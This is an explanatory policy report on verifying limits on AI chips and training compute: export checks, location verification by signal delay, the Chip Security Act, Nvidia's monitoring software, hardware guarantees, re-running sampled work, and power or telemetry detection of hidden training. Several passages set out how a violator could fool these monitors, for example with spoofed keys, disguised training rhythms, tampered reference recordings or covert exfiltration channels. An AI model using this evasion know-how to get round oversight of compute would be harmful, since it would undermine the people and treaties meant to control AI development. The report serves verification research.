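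In a customer check, the seller collects the names of the buyer's owners and executives, the intended use of the chips and the address of the facility, and compares them with American blacklists. Automated services can search corporate filings for hidden links to a blacklisted company. Auditors can confirm that the seller did this work and did not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. These checks can stop a sale but cannot show where the chips are after it. Comparing the buyer's declared use with its line of business adds little, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company in the right business.

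Customer checks would also do little to catch a state that breaks a treaty at home, since it could buy domestic chips openly through a company it controls. They matter more when a company rents computing power abroad. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule that took effect three days later. In a press release quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power abroad.

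The rule makes customer checks a condition of supplying those data centers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of chip capacity. The same applies to companies from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, in one data center or several linked ones. Suppliers must ask who the data center's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that operators already above the threshold have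 90 days to obtain a licence.

A customer with 750 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent utilisation, so the rule covers much smaller clusters than satellites can find. One weakness is that it relies on data centers to establish who owns their customers. Another is that a customer could avoid the rule by renting fewer chips from each of several unconnected providers.

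The rule's legal basis may be weak too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised companies that selling computing power was not subject to export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such sales to Chinese companies.

### Asking for a chip back

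A verifier can test whether a chip is still in the right country by asking its owner to present it for inspection. Under Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check each chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. Data centers already replace faulty chips, and BIS could lend a substitute while the original was away.

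Random sampling can detect large diversions with few requests. Suppose a company has secretly sent 20,000 of its 500,000 registered chips, or 4 percent, abroad. The chance that *n* requests all miss the diverted chips is 0.96ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 74 requests. If only 0.1 percent of the chips were missing, the verifier would need about 3,000 requests for the same confidence.

This calculation assumes that the owner cannot retrieve a diverted chip in time. That is reasonable if the chip has been smuggled across a border, but a state could easily fetch one from a hidden building 200 kilometres away. The method therefore suits export controls better than a treaty cap. Avellar and Grunewald call it "Relatively Invasive". A rival state might consider it more invasive than that, because the owner would have to reinstall a chip that a foreign government had held.

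### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted "landmark" server. It relies on attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to sign a statement about itself, and it works in four steps:

1. The landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signed reply back.
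3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the right key, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because nobody can predict the random number, the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance. The distance follows from the speed of the signal:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

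Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the chip's signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is within 0.01 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and both the network and the signing take time. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem closer unless the measurement is falsified.

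If a chip replied to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the server could rule out that the chip was in mainland China, which is well over 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Hanoi, roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need the reply within about 1.5 milliseconds. Every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 kilometres to its maximum possible distance from the server, so a verifier near a border needs fast replies and nearby servers. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further.

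Developers have already demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald treat that sum as covering only the chip software and estimate that the network of landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. Transformer breaks this down into 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the $450 million that a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents might cost.

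A violator has several ways to defeat the check. If the verifier bases its time limits on ordinary internet traffic, a fast private cable could make a distant chip look close. The verifier can avoid this by basing the limits on the speed of light, but this enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. Signals in air travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a 10-millisecond reply over a radio link would allow a distance of 1,500 kilometres. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could falsify the times. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put a copy in a device next to the landmark, and that device would answer for the chip wherever it was.

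The last attack takes a lot of work if the violator has to repeat it for every chip. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, concedes that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware but argues that a large smuggling project would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. That argument holds only if the manufacturer is honest. A state that controlled its own chipmaker could order it to keep copies of the keys, and then falsify thousands of locations at once. American verifiers would worry about this with Huawei's chips, as Chinese verifiers would with Nvidia's.

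A genuine reply shows only that a working chip is within a certain distance, not who is using it or what it is computing. A chip cannot reply if it is in a shipping crate or its owner has disconnected it from the network, so the verifier cannot tell from a missing reply whether the chip is broken, in storage or in a secret data center. With a registry, the verifier still knows how many registered chips have stopped replying and who has to explain why.

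The check was designed to show which country a chip is in, and for a treaty this is the more serious limitation. A violator would probably move its chips from a declared building to an undeclared one in the same country, and a 1,000-kilometre circle would cover both. Reducing the bound to 10 kilometres would require the whole exchange to take no more than 0.1 milliseconds. The landmark would have to be in or beside the declared data center, so the host state would have to admit a foreign device and trust it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive variant in which neighbouring systems confirm only that they are still together. It could detect the removal of part of a cluster, but not the relocation of the whole cluster.

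Avellar and Grunewald's ratings for the method, "High" and "Not Invasive", look generous by their own definitions. They describe attacks using private cables and compromised servers that a state-linked buyer might manage, and a "High" rating should rule those out. "Not Invasive" allows only the use of information that is already available, but this method requires new software on the customer's chips and regular messages to an outside server. It does disclose little, since a distance reveals much less than a visit or a customer list. The political dispute has mostly been about what else the software might do.

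### What the Chip Security Act requires

The main attempt to put location checks into law began when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42–0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro with smuggling chips to China.

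News reports have disagreed about what the bill would do. After the committee vote, Asianet Newsable reported that it "mandates location verification" (*US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). ZDNet Korea (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it would not require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown. In December, Reuters reported that chipmakers would have to track their processors (*Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, The Standard).

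ZDNet Korea's account is closer to the legislative text. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga proposed for the House defence bill in June, would require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted. Ping-based location checks would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits. A US-based company could also attest that it still has all its chips, provided that it keeps continuous control of them. The Commerce Department would choose among these options, so it could require location checks but would not have to. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

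The original bill was stricter. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it called for mechanisms that "implement location verification" and gave the department 180 days. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 extended the deadline to a year but still called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". By March 2026, the requirement referred to verifying diversion instead. The June version added that the department need only act in line with its own recommendations to Congress, and allowed it to waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness.

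The June text would also let the department build something close to a registry of exported chips. The department "may" record each chip's location and current end user, and may require designers, distributors and exporters to supply the information. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, which would give a smuggler time to move chips. A larger gap for treaty purposes is that nothing in the section directs the department to record chips inside the United States.

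The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that by November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence act included the Chip Security Act. The White House had not endorsed the bill, but in December congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two others to the final act. Eastland reported that the three bills had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the text. Eastland described the Chip Security Act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which again suggests a choice between the two. The package still had to pass, though the annual defence act has passed every year for half a century.

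### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia resisted for most of this period. By the time Reuters reported on plans for the bill in May 2025, the company had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that year that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

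Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review the representatives' reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

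Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. In December 2025, the company presented monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that helps customers manage their chips and can use network delays to estimate the chips' location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server sends read-only data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Fleet Intelligence also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

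At first, customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling because an operator could decline to install it. By November 2026, Nvidia was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software, which would let Nvidia verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits.

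Political pressure probably explains the timing. Huang had lost his post for 11 days that month over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang was also due to testify before Congress that week.

Nvidia's move has largely shown that tracking is feasible, but not that it works against a determined cheat. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not specified penalties for customers who don't comply. Even if each of those chips counts as three H100s, they make up about 1.5 percent of the world total from March 2026.

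Fleet Intelligence is also more intrusive than a simple timing check. According to Jacobs, the data it collects include power use, chip utilisation, memory traffic and communication between chips, so anyone who can see them learns something about what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. A treaty would have to specify who could see which measurements, since a verifier interested only in location would not need the other data.

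### The backdoor objection

In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. Transformer suggests that American proposals to track chips had fuelled the suspicion. Nvidia responded that its chips had no backdoors and no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely, and argued that neither should exist.

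Some American security specialists share part of this concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a device that gave the government built-in access to encrypted calls. The Clinton administration promoted the chip in the 1990s but eventually abandoned it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is imperfect because the Clipper chip let officials listen to calls, whereas a location check needs only a signed number and the time it arrives. The comparison is more apt if officials can later change what the chip's software does.

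CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that backs the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text is weaker. It says that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's security, but it does not forbid the department from requiring them. The department could also require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study.

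A Chinese buyer would also have reason to expect further demands. Foster's original plan in 2025 would have stopped chips from starting without a valid export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he still plans to propose, next year, that advanced processors verify an operating licence before connecting. Such a chip would give the licensing authority control over the owner's computing, which is far more intrusive than a distance measurement even if both use the same key.

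Technical safeguards could meet some of these objections. The chipmaker could publish the location software for inspection and limit it to signing challenges, and each side could operate landmark servers. But the buyer would still have to trust hardware from a rival's company. Transformer notes that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei, and the verifier would then face the problem of Chinese-made chips on a larger scale.

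Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to let the other track its chips. The United States has proposed location checks only for chips abroad. Beijing has repeatedly denounced the American bills, but its opposition to one-sided controls does not show how it would respond to a reciprocal registry. Malaysia, which hosts many of the data centers in question, has moved closer to a registry. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures would give the Malaysian government a count of imported chips, along with the electricity records that a foreign verifier could not obtain without its help.

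## Devices that report what the chips are computing

Location checks can confirm that a chip is in its declared building, but they can't show whether it is training a forbidden model. Two kinds of device could provide evidence about the computation itself. On-chip mechanisms are part of the AI chip or share a sealed enclosure with it. Off-chip mechanisms are separate devices, such as network taps and power meters, that technicians attach to chips already in use.

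According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error because they are closest to the computation. But the verifier has to trust the chip's supplier, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Off-chip devices could make existing chips verifiable. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around both approaches until research makes substantial progress.

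When the parties are rivals, trusting the supplier is as serious a problem for these reports as for location checks, and taking samples apart would not fully solve it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon. The layout stayed the same, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

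### What a chip can report about itself

Nvidia's chips can already use their built-in keys to attest to both their identity and their software. When an H100 starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It can then sign a report on its state, and a protected part of the server's main processor verifies that report. Cloud companies use such features to protect customers who share a machine.

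A treaty would need signed reports about the work as well. A report might confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that a training run stayed below a threshold. For a pre-release testing rule, it could show that customers are using the same model that evaluators tested. Ansari grades this kind of attestation as "requires R&D" and notes that the H100's existing features do not protect the chip from physical attacks. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also describes Nvidia's confidential computing as insufficient against highly resourced adversaries. It explores whether a verifier could instead estimate how busy a chip is from its computing effort and memory use.

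An H100 also counts the operations it performs, its memory accesses and its traffic with other chips. These counters are the cheapest starting point for on-chip metering. Ansari considers them the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Even if the counters are accurate, the verifier has to know which chips worked on the same model before it can add up their counts and compare the total with a cap. When 10,000 chips perform 10²⁵ operations together, each one counts only 10²¹.

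*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to do this accounting. The design, called a flexHEG, puts the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt and sign it. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can combine their figures and state, for example, that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also state that nobody has ever trained a model above the threshold on a given set of chips, as a cap requires. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key.

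Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, with factories that all parties can monitor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor should have a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, and suggests a certification process like the one for existing hardware security modules. Because a published design does not prove that the manufactured chip matches it, Petrie and colleagues would have experts take samples apart, which would make the risk of sabotage negligible.

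Baker and colleagues group flexHEGs with network taps because both intercept data entering or leaving a chip. This makes sense technically, but for rivals it matters more whether each side can use its own device, and with a flexHEG both sides have to rely on the same one.

### Devices outside the chip

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and record traffic at its Frankfurt site, and telecommunications companies use taps for lawful interception. For verification, the tap would send the verifier only hashes of the data.

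A power sensor has no access to the data being processed, but its readings can help show whether the prover has declared all of its workloads. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, servers that both sides have physically secured first check that the declared workloads are accurate. The verifier then adds up the computation those workloads needed and compares it with the total estimated from the sensor readings. If the declared workloads make up only 70 percent of that total, the prover has to account for the rest.

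This comparison depends on estimating how efficiently the chips ran, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s claims 35 percent utilisation but achieves 40 percent. The equivalent of 12,500 chips would then be free for undeclared work, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

### Re-running a sample of the work

In 2021, Jia and colleagues published "proof-of-learning", in which a verifier re-runs parts of a training run to confirm how a developer produced a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted this method to check compliance with rules on AI training. In Shavit's scheme, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors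 later examine a random sample of chips, and the two sides check whether re-running the transcript would lead to the saved snapshots.

Shavit's version relies on firmware in the AI chip and on a computing cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has drafted a version that needs neither. If the declared work is a chatbot's answer to a customer, the check goes as follows:

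1. A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of a few hundred chips. It calculates hashes of the data and sends only those to the verifier.
2. The prover receives a copy of the hashes and recalculates them to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. It stores the original data and keeps a record of the work behind each hash.
3. At some later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them.
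4. The prover puts the matching data into a sealed cluster inside its own data center, along with the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
5. At least three sets of computers check the data against the hashes and re-run the calculation. The prover trusts one set, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the third.
6. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the building, which amounts to "matches" or "does not match".

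The hashes prevent the prover from substituting an innocent-looking record after the challenge, because a different record would give different hashes. Each side needs to trust only its own processors. The parts that both sides must inspect are much simpler, such as glass splitters that send the same light signal to two places and links that carry data in only one direction.

A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash has failed the check outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three sets of computers disagree, no verdict is released and an investigation begins. Cankaya leaves the rules for that investigation to negotiators. Those rules matter because a state that could blame every mismatch on a technical fault would risk less by cheating.

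### How many checks a cap would need

The verifier can re-run just a small sample because a violator has to escape every check, which is also why random return requests work for chips. If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya points out that 300 checks are enough however much computing the site does.

A compute cap, however, is a fixed number of operations, so its share of total computation shrinks as the monitored fleet grows. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations would be 0.8 percent of that, and the verifier would need about 380 checks a year for a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the monitored fleet included all 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed in March 2026, the same run would be 0.004 percent of the work, and the verifier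 would need about 76,000 checks, which is still feasible for an automated system. Both figures assume that the verifier samples in proportion to computation and that a re-run exposes every false record.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed cluster. Such a proof lets the prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data. Shavit considered the cryptographic methods of 2023 too inefficient for large training runs. Cankaya cites a later system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded for a fleet of 200,000 chips, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules. These figures apply to a trained model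 answering requests, so they do not show that anyone could prove a whole training run this way.

### What the prover still gives up

If Cankaya's system works, model weights, code and customers' messages never leave the building. The verifier still receives a stream of hashes, and could get some idea of how busy the site is from the number of hashes.

The prover also has to store the data behind the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a year of records from a site with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation would take up at most 1,260 petabytes, on drives costing about €22.5 million. At the earlier figure of $45,000 per H100-equivalent, the site would cost $4.5 billion, so storage would add roughly half a percent. The security risk may matter more than the cost, because a year of outgoing traffic would include the model's answers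 to customers and would be a valuable target for thieves.

The scheme also needs a lot of physical surveillance. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data center and the devices they touch, along with sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals. Inspectors would occasionally examine the splitters and other simple parts. The sealed cluster needs the strictest protection, because the verifier's machines handle the prover's model there and even a few leaked bits could matter. A malicious machine could leak one bit by causing a false disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

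### Exact copies and missing work

Re-running a calculation can give a different answer. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. In a language model, a slight change can lead to a different next word. If the verifier accepted approximate matches, the prover could hide information in the differences.

Cankaya argues that the computation can be reproduced exactly if the prover records the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and the number of requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has built software that reproduces the arithmetic exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but has not yet made it efficient.

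Caps and declarations mainly concern training, which is harder to record than a chatbot's answers because the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data with one another. The taps would have to surround the entire training cluster or sample the very fast links inside it. Engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work on those links under realistic conditions. Baker and colleagues also say that a developer might construct data or code that passes a partial re-run without being genuine, and that researchers still need tests to detect this.

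A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place, but the same chips may also have done work that the prover left out of the record. Cankaya's taps would detect the results of that work if they left by the normal route, so a violator would have to get them out another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes filters and jamming to make such channels too slow to be useful.

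The verifier could also fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it, which would show that no room remained for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. The verifier would have to time the answers precisely to make sure they came from the right machine. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated this between neighbouring servers.

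These methods apply only to monitored chips. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the scheme needed. Off-chip devices work without those features, but the verifier still has to find the chips.

### Tests of power and activity monitoring in 2026

Software can often recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, in settings where nobody was trying to hide anything. In April 2026 Ansari found no systematic tests of deliberate evasion, but several research groups have since run such tests.

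*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from measurements Nvidia's chips already report. The data covers more than 100 hours and includes 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as other kinds of work. The classifier was 98 percent accurate overall but less accurate against some of the disguises. The readings come from the prover's own chips, which would be a further problem for a treaty verifier.

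In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded the current during 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate on model families absent from its training data, but it was less accurate when workloads were disguised in certain ways.

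Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they could miss a new disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained software on one H200 to recognize the declared work and flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods that contained hidden training, across five ways of disguising it. When run continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had mixed into declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

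The weak point is the reference recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out some legitimate activity, the monitor raises constant false alarms, which the verifier notices. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and raise no alarm. The verifier therefore needs to control the recording conditions, which requires access to the machines at least at the start. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

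False alarms would be another difficulty at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms from many chips, which a large training run would produce. But an experiment on one chip with a small model cannot show how well that would work.

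A single meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this pattern even when its timing drifts. With a meter that takes only two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that were not disguised, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

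Disguising the rhythm made runs harder to detect but required much more computation. Against the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of runs within a day. In small-scale training, that kind of disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to a large run, a model that 10,000 H100s could train openly in 29 days would take them 56 to 106 days to train in disguise.

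These results come from simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger the detector. In the simulation, one main job used about nine-tenths of the site's AI power. Even when the site was compliant, it ran several small training and fine-tuning jobs on the remaining tenth, so it is unclear whether the meter would detect a forbidden run that used a tenth of a large site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, such a run could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month.

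### How soon the devices could be ready

| Mechanism | What it would show | Hardware the verifier must trust | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | A large electrical load, or possibly the rhythm of training | Its own meter | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are probably training a model | Depends on who controls the sensors | Currently deployable with cooperation; near-term against evasion |
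| On-chip metering | How many operations the chips performed | The chip and its maker | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation | That a particular program or test ran | The chip and its maker | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Agreed facts about a run across many chips | The sealed unit and its factory | Requires R&D |
| Re-running training records | That a declared run took place as described | The logging device and the cluster for the re-run | Requires R&D |

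Ansari does not grade network taps. Cankaya aims for a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. The complete system does not yet exist, and several of its parts need engineering work and testing by people who try to defeat them.

On-chip metering would take much longer. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for the new chips to spread, so a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari worries that by then chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can regulate, and estimates that this could happen between 2032 and 2036.

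The chipmakers might move faster if customers wanted the same features. Petrie and colleagues expect some of that demand to come from companies worried about the theft of their models. They suggest that an early flexHEG could use a modified network card as its guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. This version would be ready sooner but would give less assurance against a state. They are confident that some variant of the full design is feasible, but say that adequate physical security could take several years.

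### Devices that can stop a chip

Some proposed devices could restrict the chip as well as report on it. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block controls some essential circuitry and has an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops that circuitry until the owner obtains a new signed licence. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. Ansari thinks this leaves too little room for protection against physical attacks.

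Owners could set up a flexHEG either to report what a chip is computing or to enforce rules about it. To enforce a rule, the guarantee processor might halt a training run above a certain size unless the developer had performed the required tests. A group of states would have to sign any change to the rules. Petrie and colleagues think this would help smaller countries, because even a powerful state could not easily abandon the agreement on its own. A state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by producing chips without the device.

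Even a flexHEG that only reports could contain a hidden form of control. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to block the chip unless they install a firmware update every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every chip by withholding an update. Petrie and colleagues maintain that devices that only verify would give states no new coercive power, but this is true only if the chips keep running without updates.

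An off-switch needs no inspector in the building and may reveal nothing about the owner's work. But it is more intrusive than an inspection in one respect, because it gives an outsider control over the machines. When an inspector finds a violation, he or she writes a report, and the data center keeps running while governments decide what to do. A chip that needs a license can stop because of a political dispute, an administrative error or the theft of a signing key, and any hospital or bank that depends on the data center would lose service. By contrast, if one of Cankaya's taps fails, the verifier stops receiving hashes but the chips keep computing. The backdoor objection is also stronger for a chip designed to be controlled by an outside authority.

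Several safeguards could limit this power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement action. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible rule, which would protect some uses from later changes. Under a stricter proposal, a large training run could start only after every party had signed its approval. Ansari rates this idea "speculative", partly because its designers have not decided what happens when one party fails to respond.

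### Who is paying for the work

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the flexHEG reports. Much of the work on off-chip devices comes from think tanks, universities and nonprofits. Baker and Kulp wrote their study of verification while at RAND, an American research organisation. Kimpson is at the University of Melbourne and MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Amodo Design, an engineering company, hosted the H200 used by both Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp's team. It is also developing network taps and methods for wiping memory.

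Nvidia has built attestation into its chips for commercial reasons, so it accepts the technology as a service to customers. Letting a foreign government rely on the same feature to check those customers would be a different decision. ARIA's support is also limited evidence of acceptability, because commissioning a design does not commit Britain to installing it in its own data centers.

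## Inspectors in data centers and chip factories

Inspectors can already count chips in a data center, while most devices that report on computation are still years away. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and they estimate that a verifier could begin counting chips at declared sites within a year. They see the main obstacle as political, because foreign inspectors would need access to buildings that hold some of a state's most valuable equipment and data. Ansari notes that inspections also take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

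### A visit from start to finish

Under the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose for American export controls, the operator sends the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet them before the inspection begins. The inspectors need the list because they can't notice a missing chip unless they know it should be there. Even a rough idea of how many chips should be there can help. If a company has bought about 20,000 chips and its only building has room for 2,000, the inspectors have found a problem before checking any serial numbers.

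On arrival, the inspectors check the identity of the people who meet them. Some then watch the exits, as American and Soviet inspectors could under the START I treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes the same precaution for data centers, since staff might otherwise move chips out of a room just before the inspectors reach it. Other inspectors compare the building with its floor plan and look for hidden rooms.

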